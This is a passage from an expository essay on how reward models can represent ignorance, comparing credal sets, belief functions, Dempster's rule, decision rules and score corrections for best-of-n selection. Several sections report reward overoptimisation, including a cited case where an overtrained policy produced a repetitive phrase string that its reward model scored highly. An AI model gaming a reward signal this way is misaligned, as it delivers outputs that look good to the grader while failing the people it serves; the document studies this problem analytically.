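A bettor with a single probability cannot abstain in this way. If one side of a bet has an expected value of −0.1, the other has +0.1, so at least one side always looks acceptable. A bettor who assigns a probability of 0.5 to both the unrated output and the split output will buy tickets on either at 0.45 with equal readiness. That seems a strange way to suspend judgment, though some Bayesians would say that a probability of 0.5 already expresses suspended judgment.

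The committee can behave strangely too. Suppose the chance that the next rater approves of one output is exactly 0.5, the chance for another output is some completely unknown d, and the two verdicts are independent. We then hear only that the rater gave both outputs the *same* verdict. The chance that the rater approved of the first output becomes

0.5d / (0.5d + 0.5(1 − d)) = d

Because d could be anything, the estimate has widened from a single point to the interval [0, 1]. Philosophers call this dilation. Critics find it absurd that such an uninformative remark could undo a precise estimate. A defender can answer that the remark ties the well-understood output to one we know nothing about. A flat distribution over d avoids dilation and leaves the answer at 0.5, but only by assuming that high and low values of d are equally plausible.

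Walley's formula needs ratings of the output being scored, but developers mostly use reward models on new outputs that nobody has rated. Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025) note in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* that machine-learning researchers typically build the set from several trained predictors and use the lowest and highest predictions as the ends of an interval. But if all the predictors learned from the same ratings, they may agree about an unfamiliar output because they share a mistake, which would make the interval narrow even with little evidence.

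### Measuring the ignorance in a set

The width of the interval is the simplest measure of ignorance. Another measure, which the encyclopedia takes from the philosopher Franz Huber, is how far the evidence is silent:

1 − (lower P(approve) + lower P(disapprove))

For the barely rated output, this is 1 − (0 + 0.5) = 0.5. With only two verdicts, it always equals the width of the approval interval, because the lower probability of disapproval is 1 minus the upper probability of approval.

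Several more general measures also reduce to the width in this case. Hofman and colleagues discuss the generalised Hartley measure, which counts how many possibilities cannot be distinguished using the evidence. Chau and colleagues propose Maximum Mean Imprecision, roughly the largest gap between upper and lower expected values over a chosen class of reward functions. They tested it on classifiers that can withhold an answer when their uncertainty is highest. It performed well against established measures and was especially useful with many classes, where some older methods require too much computation.

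Other measures can mislead. One proposal subtracts the smallest entropy of any distribution in the set from the largest. It scores both the barely rated output and the unrated one at 1 bit, because each interval contains a certainty and an even chance. It also gives the rejected output 0.14 but the split one only 0.0003, although both have a hundred ratings. Hofman and colleagues report that nobody has yet found a fully satisfactory way to divide the uncertainty in a credal set into ignorance and disagreement.

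Even the width of the interval doesn't always measure how much evidence there is. If two equally reliable witnesses disagree about whether a coin favours heads or tails, a committee that takes both seriously will have a wide interval, despite having more evidence than a committee that heard only one of them.

### A belief function

Belief functions represent the undetermined part directly. They come from Arthur Dempster's statistical work in the 1960s and Glenn Shafer's 1976 book *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*. The method divides a total weight of 1 among *sets* of possible answers, so evidence can support a group of answers without singling one out. *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, a textbook chapter on medical reasoning, gives the example of a patient with jaundice. If a finding suggests a problem inside the liver, and so either hepatitis or cirrhosis, but doesn't favour one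 over the other, the weight goes to the pair.

For a reward there are just two answers, good and bad, where "good" means that the next rater approves. A belief function needs three weights, or masses, which add up to 1:

m(good) + m(bad) + m(undetermined) = 1

The belief in "good" is the mass that definitely supports it, m(good). Its plausibility is all the mass that does not contradict it, m(good) + m(undetermined). In *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, Denœux (2018) represents complete ignorance by putting all the mass on the full list of answers. This is the belief function for an unknown verdict, ⊥.

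Walley's intervals turn out to be belief functions in a different notation. Denœux (2006), in *Constructing Belief Functions from Sample Data Using Multinomial Confidence Regions*, gives the general formula. With s = 2 the masses are

m(good) = k / (N + 2), m(bad) = (N − k) / (N + 2), m(undetermined) = 2 / (N + 2)

| Output | m(good) | m(bad) | m(undetermined) | Belief and plausibility of "good" |
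|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 and 0.51 |
| Rejected | 0 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 and 0.02 |
| Barely rated | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 and 0.50 |
| Unrated | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 |

Belief and plausibility match the lower and upper ends of Walley's intervals exactly. With s = 1, the formula gives the solution Dempster had already found for two outcomes by a different method.

With two possible answers, any interval can be converted into three masses and vice versa. The two notations differ when a grader has to combine several pieces of evidence.

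### Combining evidence

Dempster's rule combines belief functions from independent sources. It multiplies each mass from one source by each mass from the other and assigns the product to whatever answers the two sets share. Good and undetermined share "good", for example, so their product supports "good". Good and bad share nothing, and their product counts as conflict. The rule adds up all the conflict, K, discards it, and scales up the rest:

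m₁₂(A) = [sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all B and C that share exactly A] / (1 − K)

Suppose a test suite gives a program 0.6 for good and 0.4 for undetermined, while a human reviewer gives 0.5 for bad and 0.5 for undetermined. The products are 0.3 for good, 0.2 for bad, 0.2 for undetermined and 0.3 for conflict. Removing the conflict and dividing the other three by their sum, 0.7, gives about 0.43 for good, 0.29 for bad and 0.29 for undetermined.

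The rule handles unknown verdicts well because a source that puts all its mass on undetermined leaves the other source's belief function unchanged. Averaging scores doesn't preserve the informed judge's score in this way. If one judge gives 0.9 and another has no idea, recording the second judge's ignorance as 0.5 lowers the average to 0.7, and recording it as 0 lowers the average to 0.45.

But Dempster's rule is unsuitable for pooling ratings. Suppose two surveys each find that 60 of 100 raters approve, so each gives 0.59 for good, 0.39 for bad and 0.02 for undetermined. Pooling the ratings gives 120 approvals out of 200 and an interval of [0.59, 0.60]. Dempster's rule instead gives a belief of 0.69, and further surveys with the same result would push it towards 1. It treats the surveys as separate pieces of evidence about a single fact, but they are samples that give the same estimate of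 a proportion. Denœux warns that treating a belief function as the lower limit of a set of probabilities is incompatible with Dempster's rule. A developer should therefore pool ratings by counting them and keep Dempster's rule for combining different kinds of evidence about one fact.

### Zadeh's two doctors

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh raised the best-known objection to the rule in a 1984 review of Shafer's book. Two doctors examine a patient. One gives 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, and the other gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. *Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025) works through the arithmetic. The conflict is

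K = 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.9999

Only the tumour keeps any mass, 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dividing by 1 − K, which is also 0.0001, gives a mass of 1. Under the rule, then, the patient certainly has a brain tumour, which both doctors considered very unlikely.

Two judges of an AI system's output could produce the same result. If one gives 0.99 to "correct", the other gives 0.99 to "wrong", and each gives the remaining 0.01 to "off-topic", their combined judgment is that the output is certainly off-topic. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) uses 0.9 and 0.1 and still gets certainty for the minority opinion.

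Defenders of the rule reply that the example describes the doctors badly. A doctor who puts no mass on concussion and none on undetermined has ruled concussion out completely. If both doctors are infallible, the tumour is the only diagnosis left. Real doctors make mistakes, and an analyst can allow for this by discounting, which means moving part of each doctor's mass to undetermined before applying the rule. Treating each doctor as 99% reliable is enough to reduce the mass on the tumour from 1 to 0.015 and give meningitis and concussion 0.49 each.

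In a related 2005 reply, Rolf Haenni argued that the surprising result came from the modelling, not the rule. *Zadeh Example*, in the documentation of the R package dst, develops this idea by assuming that at least one doctor is right, rather than that both are. Combining the evidence then gives 0.98 to "meningitis or concussion", which is what most people would conclude.

*DSmT*, which presents a rival theory, objects that Haenni solved a modified example and left the original problem open. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* accepts that users should check for conflict, but argues that no theory gives them a way to know in advance when to trust the result. It also opposes using discounting to repair a strange answer after it has appeared.

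*Imprecise Belief Fusion Facing a DST benchmark problem* (2024) adds a case in which the problem remains even when conflict is low. One doctor gives some mass to disease A and the rest to "A or B". The other divides the mass between "A or B", a third disease C, and undetermined. Dempster's rule returns the first doctor's opinion unchanged, whatever numbers the second doctor reports. But here too, the first doctor has ruled out a disease, C, with complete certainty. If the first doctor kept even a little mass on undetermined, the second opinion would affect the result.

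The reply about fallible sources therefore seems right, but anyone using it to combine AI judges needs an estimate of each judge's reliability before seeing the verdicts. The judges also need to be independent, which is doubtful if they run on the same language model and tend to make the same mistakes.

*Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap--Dunn logic* (2022) describes another response, a rule that moves the conflicting mass to undetermined. In Zadeh's example, 0.9999 of the mass becomes undetermined and only 0.0001 supports the tumour. This avoids a false certainty, but it treats two experts who contradict each other like two who know nothing. A developer would want to know about the contradiction, because it may result from a faulty judge or an ambiguous question.

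Philippe Smets, who developed his own version of the theory, used a rule that skips the final division and keeps 0.9999 as a separate mass on the empty set, meaning "none of the listed answers". This mass can serve as a warning that the sources contradict each other or that the true answer is missing from the list. Of the rules considered here, Smets's comes closest to separating disapproval, ignorance and conflict.

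### Turning a belief function back into one probability

A system must eventually choose an output, and many methods for choosing need a single probability. *Constructing the Pignistic Probability Function in a Context of Uncertainty* (Smets, 2013, first published around 1990) distinguishes the level at which someone holds beliefs, represented by belief functions, from the level at which they act on them, represented by probabilities. Smets called the second level "pignistic", from the Latin *pignus*, a bet.

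The pignistic transform divides the mass on each set equally among its members. In a choice between good and bad, this means

BetP(good) = m(good) + m(undetermined) / 2

For the split output this is 0.49 + 0.01 = 0.50, and for the unrated output it is 0 + 0.50 = 0.50, so the transform erases the distinction between them that the belief function was meant to preserve. The rejected output gets 0.01 and the barely rated one gets 0.25. All four values equal Laplace's estimates, because k/(N + 2) plus half of 2/(N + 2) is (k + 1)/(N + 2).

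Smets derived the transform from a few requirements. The central one applies to mixtures, such as when a coin toss decides which of two outputs a rater will see. Averaging the two belief functions and then converting the result to a probability should give the same probability as converting each one first and then averaging. Together with some weaker conditions, such as treating all the answers alike, this requirement allows only equal division.

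Smets would not have seen the shared 0.50 as a defect, because the belief function remains available after the bet, and new evidence should update the belief function instead of the probability. This is a good defence of a system that stores both, but it doesn't help if the reward model outputs only the probability as a scalar reward.

Another weakness of the transform is that it depends on how finely we divide the answers. For an unrated output, splitting "bad" into "wrong" and "off-topic" lowers the probability of "good" from 1/2 to 1/3, although nobody has learned anything. Walley's interval for "good" stays at [0, 1]. Denœux gives the example of an investor who weighs three economic scenarios equally. If the investor divides one scenario according to whether there is life on Mars, a different investment comes out best.

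Converting the masses into a probability also brings Zadeh's problem back. *The Generalized Pignistic Transformation* notes that Smets's version of the transform divides by 1 minus the mass on the empty set. If the two doctors' combined evidence puts 0.9999 on the empty set and 0.0001 on the tumour, this division gives the tumour a probability of 1. The record of the conflict is therefore useful only if someone checks it before the conversion.

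Applying the same idea to a credal set still assumes a flat distribution. In a later paper, *Belief Induced by the Partial Knowledge of the Probabilities*, Smets shows that the result is the probability we would get by treating all the distributions in the set as equally likely. And because the transform always divides undetermined mass equally, it has no setting for caution, as *An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions* (2019) points out. A system that wants to treat ignorance more cautiously has to work with the interval or the masses, and needs a further rule for choosing between them.

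| Representation | What it separates | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Single probability (Laplace's rule) | A hundred disapprovals from two, but not an even split from no ratings | Only one number to store, but users cannot tell how much evidence lies behind it |
| Beta distribution | All four outputs | Two numbers and a starting distribution, which matters most when ratings are few |
| Credal set (Walley's model) | All four outputs, with disapproval in the position of the interval and ignorance in its width | A choice of s and a rule for comparing overlapping intervals; new information can widen an interval |
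| Belief function | All four outputs, and also conflict between sources if the combination rule keeps it | Estimates of each source's reliability, and independent sources for Dempster's rule; the number of possible masses roughly doubles with each added answer |
| Pignistic probability | The same as Laplace's rule when s = 2 | The result depends on how finely we divide the possible answers |

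## Is an expected reward enough?

An interval or a belief function can distinguish an output that nobody has rated from one that divides its raters, but a developer who only has to decide what to do with each output may not need the distinction. There is a simple argument that one number, the expected reward, is enough. It makes four assumptions:

- The developer's aim is to maximise the expected reward.
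- The grader supplies a calibrated expectation, meaning that outputs with the same evidence behind them really do earn their score on average.
- The developer can only accept or reject each output.
- Nothing searches for outputs whose scores are too high.

Suppose an accepted output earns its reward, a rejected one earns 0, and outputs with score m earn m on average. The developer should then accept any output with a score above 0. Two outputs with equal scores should get the same decision, whether the scores come from a hundred ratings or none. Likewise, in best-of-n selection the developer should choose the output with the highest score. The argument is valid, so anyone who wants a second number for ignorance has to reject at least one of the assumptions. The last assumption already fails in best-of-n selection and in training, because both favour outputs that the grader overrates.

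### When the developer can inspect an output

Developers can usually do more than accept or reject an output. They can rerun a crashed test, look for another source or ask an expert. Suppose that accepting a good output earns a reward of +1, accepting a bad one earns −1 and rejecting either earns 0, and that inspecting an output before deciding subtracts 0.1 from the reward. Two outputs each have an even chance of being good, so accepting either has an expected reward of 0.

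One is a program whose tests nobody has run. Running them would show whether it works, and the developer could then accept a working program and reject a broken one. Inspection is worth

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.1 = 0.4

The other output is a joke that half of all users enjoy and half find offensive, and the developer doesn't know which kind of user will see it. Inspecting the joke wouldn't reveal that, so it would only lose the developer 0.1. The developer can therefore earn at most 0 from the joke, compared with 0.4 from the program, although the two outputs have the same expected reward.

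Even when the developer can inspect outputs, the mean is enough if inspection always reveals whether an output is good. An output with probability p of being good earns p − 0.1 if the developer inspects it and 2p − 1 if the developer accepts it unseen, so inspection is best when p lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The mean is 2p − 1, so the developer can calculate p from it. The mean fails in the example because inspection helps with only one of the two outputs.

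An "unknown" verdict is only a rough guide to whether further inspection would help. If a fire has destroyed the only records that could confirm a claim, the correct verdict is "unknown", but further inspection would be useless. Ideally, a grader would report how much a further check is likely to reveal.

We can put a lower limit on what the missing distinction costs. Take any summary that is the same in two states with different best actions. Among outputs with that summary, let the states have probabilities q and 1 − q. Let g be the payoff gap, the least that a wrong action can cost in either state. No action is best in both states, so any action costs at least g in one of them. The expected loss is therefore at least

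g × min(q, 1 − q)

or the payoff gap times the probability of the rarer state. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the loss is then an average of losses that are all at least this large.

A wrong action loses 0.4 on the program and 0.1 on the joke, so g is 0.1. If half the outputs are of each kind, the developer must lose at least 0.05 per output compared with one who could tell the two kinds apart. Inspecting everything loses exactly that much, since it earns (0.4 − 0.1)/2 = 0.15 on average instead of 0.20. If only 1% of the outputs were jokes, inspecting everything would lose just 0.001 per output, which may be less than it costs to build a better grader.

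### Does the evidence always support one expectation?

A reward model's scores can be calibrated on average and still be wrong for unfamiliar outputs. Suppose that outputs with a score of 0.2 do earn 0.2 on average, but three-quarters of them resemble the training data and earn 0.4, while the rest are unfamiliar and earn −0.4. Accepting the unfamiliar outputs would be a mistake. A developer who knows how similar outputs turned out can correct this by scoring the familiar outputs 0.4 and the unfamiliar ones −0.4, which still requires only one number per output.

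Without any such record, it's less clear that the grader should have a single expectation. The economist Daniel Ellsberg published the classic example in 1961. An urn contains 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single set of probabilities r, b and y for the three colours fits both preferences, because the first requires r > b, while the second requires b + y > r + y, and so b > r.

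A credal set in which the probability of blue ranges from 0 to 2/3 can account for Ellsberg's choices. The lower probabilities are then 1/3 for red, 0 for blue, 2/3 for "not red" and 1/3 for "not blue". Ranking the bets by these numbers puts red above blue and "not red" above "not blue".

A common preference may still be unwise. The encyclopedia mentions experiments in which the pattern is rarer than people usually suppose. It also describes a rival explanation, that people suspect whoever offers the bet of having manipulated the odds. That suspicion would be reasonable for a reward model, because a policy in training moves towards outputs that the model overrates. But then the reason for caution is the manipulation, not the ignorance itself.

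### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational agent always has precise probabilities. Suppose someone offers you two bets on a claim H, one right after the other, and tells you about both in advance:

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5, so it would be a mistake to reject both. A person with a single probability for H never makes this mistake, because bet A has a positive expected value whenever that probability is below 60%, and bet B whenever it is above 40%. But if your probability is the interval from 10% to 80%, the expected value of bet A ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and that of bet B from −$7.50 to $10. It seems natural to say that you may then reject either bet, in which case you may reject both.

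Elga considers several ways out, but each has a problem. You could bet according to the midpoint of the interval, 45%. A ticket that pays $100 if H is true would then be worth exactly $45 to you, but evidence that is too vague for a precise probability should also be too vague for a precise price. You could narrow your interval after each choice so that later choices fit with it, but then putting on a raincoat would make you more confident that it will rain. Or you could treat bet B as compulsory once you have rejected bet A. However, rejecting A doesn't change what B pays, so someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat B differently.

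Elga acknowledged a gap in this argument in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). Suppose you always choose the option with the highest minimum expected value, and you know that you will do so again. If you accept bet A, you will then accept bet B to guarantee the $5. If you reject bet A, you will reject bet B too and get nothing. You can foresee this, so you accept both. Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* also defends imprecise probabilities against Elga.

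In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014), Bradley and Steele argue more generally that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. According to the encyclopedia, they even defend rules that permit rejecting both bets. They also observe that if Elga's reasoning worked, it would show that any two goods are comparable, which seems too strong.

Looking ahead is of little use to a grader that scores outputs one at a time. Suppose exactly one of two diagnoses of a software fault is right. Following up the right one gains 15, and following up the wrong one loses 10. A grader with the same interval of 10% to 80% that approves an output only if its lower expected reward is positive will reject both diagnoses and miss a guaranteed gain of 5 from following up both. Elga's objection therefore still applies to one of the most obvious ways to use intervals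 in a reward system.

### Dilation and unwanted information

Another objection to credal sets is dilation, in which new evidence widens an estimate whichever way the evidence turns out. Learning that a rater gave a familiar output the same verdict as an unknown one can widen the familiar output's estimate from 0.5 to [0, 1], and learning that the verdicts differed would widen it just as much.

Seidenfeld and Wasserman analysed dilation mathematically in 1993. The philosopher Roger White later based an objection on it, using the Reflection Principle, under which your present opinion should match the opinion you expect to have in future. If you know that your estimate will be [0, 1] whatever you hear, then by this principle it should be [0, 1] now, yet it is 0.5.

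Joyce's defence of imprecise probabilities (2010) relies on picturing a credal set as a committee. Suppose one member gives the unknown output a chance d of approval. That member's estimate for the familiar output becomes d after hearing "same" and 1 − d after hearing "different". These two estimates are equally likely and average 0.5, so each member satisfies the principle. The committee's interval is [0, 1] in both cases, but its members hold different opinions in each. Topey, in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, argues that Joyce's account combined with the principle can still lead to inconsistent beliefs. If so, defenders of the account would have to give up the principle or accept a precise probability in White's case.

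Joyce's reply seems right about the committee, but it also means a reward model that reports only the ends of each interval leaves out how its estimates for different outputs are connected.

Dilation can also make free information unwelcome. Suppose that accepting the familiar output earns 1 if the rater approves and −0.8 if not, for an expected reward of 0.1. A developer who maximises the lower expected reward will accept it. But if the developer first learns whether the verdict matches the one on the unknown output, the lower expected reward falls to −0.8 whatever the answer. The developer then rejects the output and earns 0. Knowing this in advance, the developer would give up almost 0.1 in reward to avoid learning the answer. Elga notes in a correction that the rule that escapes the two bets sometimes has this consequence. With a single probability, free information never lowers the expected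 reward of someone who uses it well.

### Rules for choosing between intervals

A developer who uses credal sets despite these problems needs a rule for choosing between outputs. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares most of the usual ones, and Denœux describes the Hurwicz criterion, which mixes the best and worst cases:

- **Maximising the lower expectation** chooses the output with the highest lower expected reward.
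- **The Hurwicz criterion** ranks outputs by α × lower + (1 − α) × upper, where α is a degree of pessimism between 0 and 1.
- **Interval dominance** removes an output if its upper expected reward is below the lower expected reward of another.
- **Maximality** removes an output if some other output has a higher expected reward under every distribution in the set.
- **E-admissibility** keeps an output only if it has the highest expected reward under at least one distribution in the set.

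Walley's model gives the interval [0.49, 0.51] for an output that half of 100 raters approve, [0, 0.02] for one that all 100 reject, and [0, 1] for one that nobody has rated. Suppose the expected rewards of these three outputs can vary independently.

| Rule | Split | Rejected | Unrated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower expectation | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | Split wins; rejected and unrated tie |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.75 | 0.495 | 0.005 | 0.25 | Split, then unrated, then rejected |
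| Hurwicz, α = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 | Split and unrated tie |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.25 | 0.505 | 0.015 | 0.75 | Unrated wins |
| Interval dominance, maximality or E-admissibility | Keep | Remove | Keep | No choice between split and unrated |

Maximising the lower expectation treats an unknown output as a bad one, so a developer who plans to use only this rule could have given the unrated output a zero from the start. The Hurwicz criterion has the same effect when α is 1, and when α is 0.5 it gives the unrated output 0.50, as Laplace's rule does. Any rule that ranks all the outputs has to place unrated ones somewhere on the scale from bad to good.

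The rules in the last row avoid this by leaving some pairs unranked, but the developer then needs another way to choose among the outputs that remain. If the system discards everything except a clear winner, it again treats an unrated output the same way as a rejected one.

Interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility can give different results when one unknown fact affects several outputs. Suppose an unknown share t of users likes only short answers and everyone else likes only long ones, so a short answer has an expected reward of t and a long one 1 − t. A medium-length answer has an expected reward of 0.4 whatever t is. Interval dominance and maximality keep all three answers. E-admissibility removes the medium one, because the better of the other two always has an expected reward of at least 0.5. Maximising the lower expectation, however, would choose the medium answer.

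Troffaes uses a similar example to argue for E-admissibility. Tossing a coin to choose between the short and long answers earns 0.5 on average for every value of t, so there is no good reason to choose an answer that earns 0.4. Interval dominance is the most lenient of these rules. It would keep even a copy of the short answer with a typo that lowers its reward by 0.05, whereas maximality would remove the copy because the original is always better.

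Interval dominance also needs the least computation of the three when there are many outputs. Comparing 100 outputs requires 200 lower or upper expectations, compared with 9,900 for maximality. Interval dominance never removes an output that maximality or E-admissibility would keep, so it can be used as a first filter.

The choice of decision rule can matter as much as the evidence. Denœux applied five classical rules to one table of investments, and each of the four investments worth considering came first under at least one rule.

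### Do intervals improve decisions?

In *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis compared a single-probability player with players using nine rules for imprecise probabilities. In each game, the players saw four new tosses of a simulated coin of unknown bias, then bet on it or abstained. Each test lasted 1,000 games, with the coin's chance of heads set to one of five values from 0.1 to 0.9. The single-probability player started from a flat distribution and maximised expected winnings. It earned significantly more on average than the others, and no rule beat it at any of the five biases. It was also better at avoiding net losses, because players who abstained early on had no winnings to cover their later losses.

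This is good evidence for using a single number when the problem is stable and feedback is plentiful. The coin's bias stayed the same throughout each test, and the players saw new tosses whether or not they bet. Neither condition holds for a reward model that scores an unfamiliar kind of output and gets no feedback on it.

Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, use interval dominance to decide when a language model should give a single answer. They train five adapters (small sets of extra weights) for the same model, using different settings and samples of the data. The lowest and highest probabilities that the adapters give an answer form its interval. The system commits to an answer if its lowest probability exceeds the highest probability of every alternative. Otherwise, it returns all the answers that no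 alternative beats in this way.

Keeping each adapter's probabilities separate preserves disagreement that averaging would hide. If one adapter gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the average is the same as if both had given 0.5 and 0.5.

The researchers tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, the system committed 73–91% of the time and was right in 89–98% of those cases. On one of the question sets, replacing the supporting fact with an irrelevant one cut the commitment rate from 87–92% to 65–71%. On conversational questions with free-form answers, replacing the passage cut the rate from 31–48% to 4–8%. The researchers did not have to tune a confidence threshold to get this behaviour.

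Most of the gain in accuracy, however, seems to come from training the adapters rather than from keeping their predictions separate. On the 80% of conversational questions that each method ranked as safest to answer, Google's Gemma-2-9B was right 85.0% of the time with the credal method, 84.5% with the same adapters averaged together, and 79.5% in its original form.

The lower probability was more useful for detecting corrupted evidence. On trivia questions with a passage, it scored 0.882 at separating corrupted inputs from intact ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best result from the averaged adapters was 0.723. On another model, Qwen2.5-7B, a measure based on the averaged adapters did better than the lower probability.

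Manchingal and colleagues also give a version for cases where a wrong answer has a known penalty. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one loses κ and abstaining scores 0, the system commits when the lower probability is at least κ/(1 + κ). With κ = 1 the threshold is 0.5, so the system withholds an answer whether its interval is [0.1, 0.9] or [0.1, 0.2]. At that penalty, this version and interval dominance agreed on whether to commit for almost every prompt. The system therefore treats ignorance separately mainly when someone uses the list of remaining answers.

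Like other intervals built from several predictors, these can be narrow because the adapters share a mistake. Adding adapters can only widen the intervals, so the same width means different things for different numbers of adapters.

Another option is to base the interval's width on the amount of relevant evidence. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) does this by counting the training examples that resemble a new input, with closer ones counting for more. In a test on increasingly corrupted images of blood cells, its intervals widened substantially as accuracy fell, while the intervals from the comparison methods barely changed.

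They also tested a simulated driver that had to plan a route from past records. A short route crossed three hazardous squares and led to a crash on about 27% of drives, but it had a better expected reward than a safe detour. A driver that maximised the estimated expected reward always took the short route, and this was not due to estimation error. If a 27% crash rate is unacceptable, either the reward for crashing is too high or the expected reward is not the right aim.

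The other two drivers both tried to limit their worst outcomes, so comparing them isolates the effect of accounting for ignorance. The first used the recorded crash rate as its estimate, so when the records contained no crash, it treated the hazard as safe and drove into it. The second used a credal set and never crashed, however few records it had.

The losing driver used an unusually poor estimate, though. It put the chance of a crash at zero for a square with two safe crossings and no crashes, while Laplace's rule would have put it at 25%. Löhr and colleagues did not include a driver that used an estimate like Laplace's, so their comparison shows that relying on a recorded crash rate of zero is dangerous when records are few, but it does not show that avoiding the danger requires more than one number.

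## What goes wrong when a score that hides ignorance selects outputs?

The simulated driver ended up in danger because it chose its route by a recorded crash rate of zero. Best-of-n selection repeats this mistake on a larger scale, because it compares the scores of many outputs and keeps the output with the highest.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a reward model scores n outputs, and each score equals the output's true value plus an error that is zero on average. No single score is biased. Let w be the output with the highest score and b the output with the highest true value. Then

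E[score of w] ≥ E[score of b] = value of b ≥ E[value of w]

The first step holds because w has the highest score by definition, the second because the error on b is zero on average, and the third because no output is worth more than b. So on average, the winner's score overstates its value whenever errors can change which output wins.

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. In their simplest example, three options are each worth 0, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option is disappointed by 0.85 on average. The disappointment is smaller when the options differ more in true value. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some faulty simulation results, but this pattern still held.

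A reward model's errors usually vary in size. Suppose it scores 16 outputs that all have a true value of 0, with independent, normally distributed errors. The errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 for the eight outputs that resemble the training data and 1.0 for the eight that are unfamiliar. The highest score averages 0.14 among the familiar outputs and 1.42 among the unfamiliar ones. The highest-scoring output overall is unfamiliar about 99% of the time, with a score near 1.4 despite its true value of 0.

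The only harm here is a false impression of quality, since all 16 outputs are equally good. But if the unfamiliar outputs were worth −0.5, one of them would still be selected about 91% of the time. Producing more outputs makes the problem worse, because the largest of 100 such errors averages 2.5 and the largest of 1,000 averages 3.2.

Training a policy against a reward model can search much harder than this. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) describes a user asking for a company that gives back to the community. After too much training, the policy answered with a long string of phrases like "quality and quality and ensure". The reward model scored this answer 7.1, while the larger model that had supplied its training labels scored it −0.9.

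### Correcting the score

The scores in these examples are right on average for outputs of a given value. A developer needs something different, namely scores that are right on average for outputs with a given score. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with prior knowledge about how good the options tend to be. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) points out that an article published a year after theirs used the same kind of method, hierarchical Bayesian analysis. If true values and errors are both normally distributed, the correction is

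corrected score = m + [τ² / (τ² + s²)] × (score − m)

where m is the average true value, τ is the standard deviation of true values and s is the standard deviation of the error. With m = 0 and τ = 0.5, a familiar output keeps 96% of its score and an unfamiliar one keeps 20%, which reduces a score of 1.42 to 0.28.

If the prior is right, the selected output is no longer worse on average than its score predicts, however many outputs compete. The corrected score is the output's expected value given everything the reward model has observed, so selecting by it adds no error. This is a good argument for reporting a single number, because the reward model's uncertainty is needed to compute the corrected score, but the developer only needs the result.

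Getting m and τ right is difficult because they must also be right for unfamiliar outputs, which few people have rated. Training also changes the policy, so a prior that fitted its earlier outputs may not fit its current ones.

### When the penalty becomes disapproval

Many researchers make a simpler correction by subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from each score, which gives a lower confidence bound. Subtracting two standard deviations lowers each familiar output's score by 0.2 and each unfamiliar output's score by 2.0. In the example with 16 outputs worth 0, the best familiar score then averages −0.06 and the best unfamiliar score −0.58, and a familiar output scores highest about 80% of the time.

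But suppose the choice is between the eight familiar outputs, still worth 0, and a single unfamiliar output worth 0.5. Selecting by raw score would pick the unfamiliar output, the best of the nine, 64% of the time. With the penalty, its score averages −1.5 and it is selected only about 7.5% of the time, compared with 11% for a random draw.

After the penalty, a familiar output would need a true value of −1.3 to get the same average score as the unfamiliar output. The penalty again makes ignorance count as disapproval, so anyone who sees only the final number would conclude that the reward model had detected a flaw in the unfamiliar output, when it only lacked evidence. The Bayesian correction is less severe and, with the same prior as before, selects the good output 43% of the time.

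The right size for the penalty also depends on how many outputs compete. With 50 familiar and 50 unfamiliar outputs, all worth 0, an unfamiliar one gets the top score about two-thirds of the time, even after two standard deviations are subtracted from each unfamiliar output's score. The same penalty that is too harsh for a group of nine is too lenient for a group of a hundred.

Penalties are still reasonable if unfamiliar outputs tend to be worse, or if one very bad choice would do more harm than many missed opportunities. But the developer needs evidence that one of these conditions holds, and the standard deviation alone doesn't provide it.

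### How reward models estimate their own uncertainty

Corrections and penalties both require an estimate of the error in each score. The most common way to get one is to train an ensemble, a group of reward models with different random starting weights and sometimes different training data. The average of their scores serves as the reward, and the standard deviation serves as the estimate of uncertainty.

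Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models with the same data and settings. The models' scores for the same correct answer about who created Superman varied widely. Some of the variation in an ensemble can be meaningless, though, because a reward model's scores have no fixed zero. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a term to the training objective to keep each model's scores centred on zero.

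Training many full models takes a lot of compute, so *RewardUQ* tests versions that need less, such as 20 small networks that share one language model, or eight sets of adapter weights. Another version runs a single model 20 times, switching off a random selection of its internal features each time, to get 20 slightly different scores.

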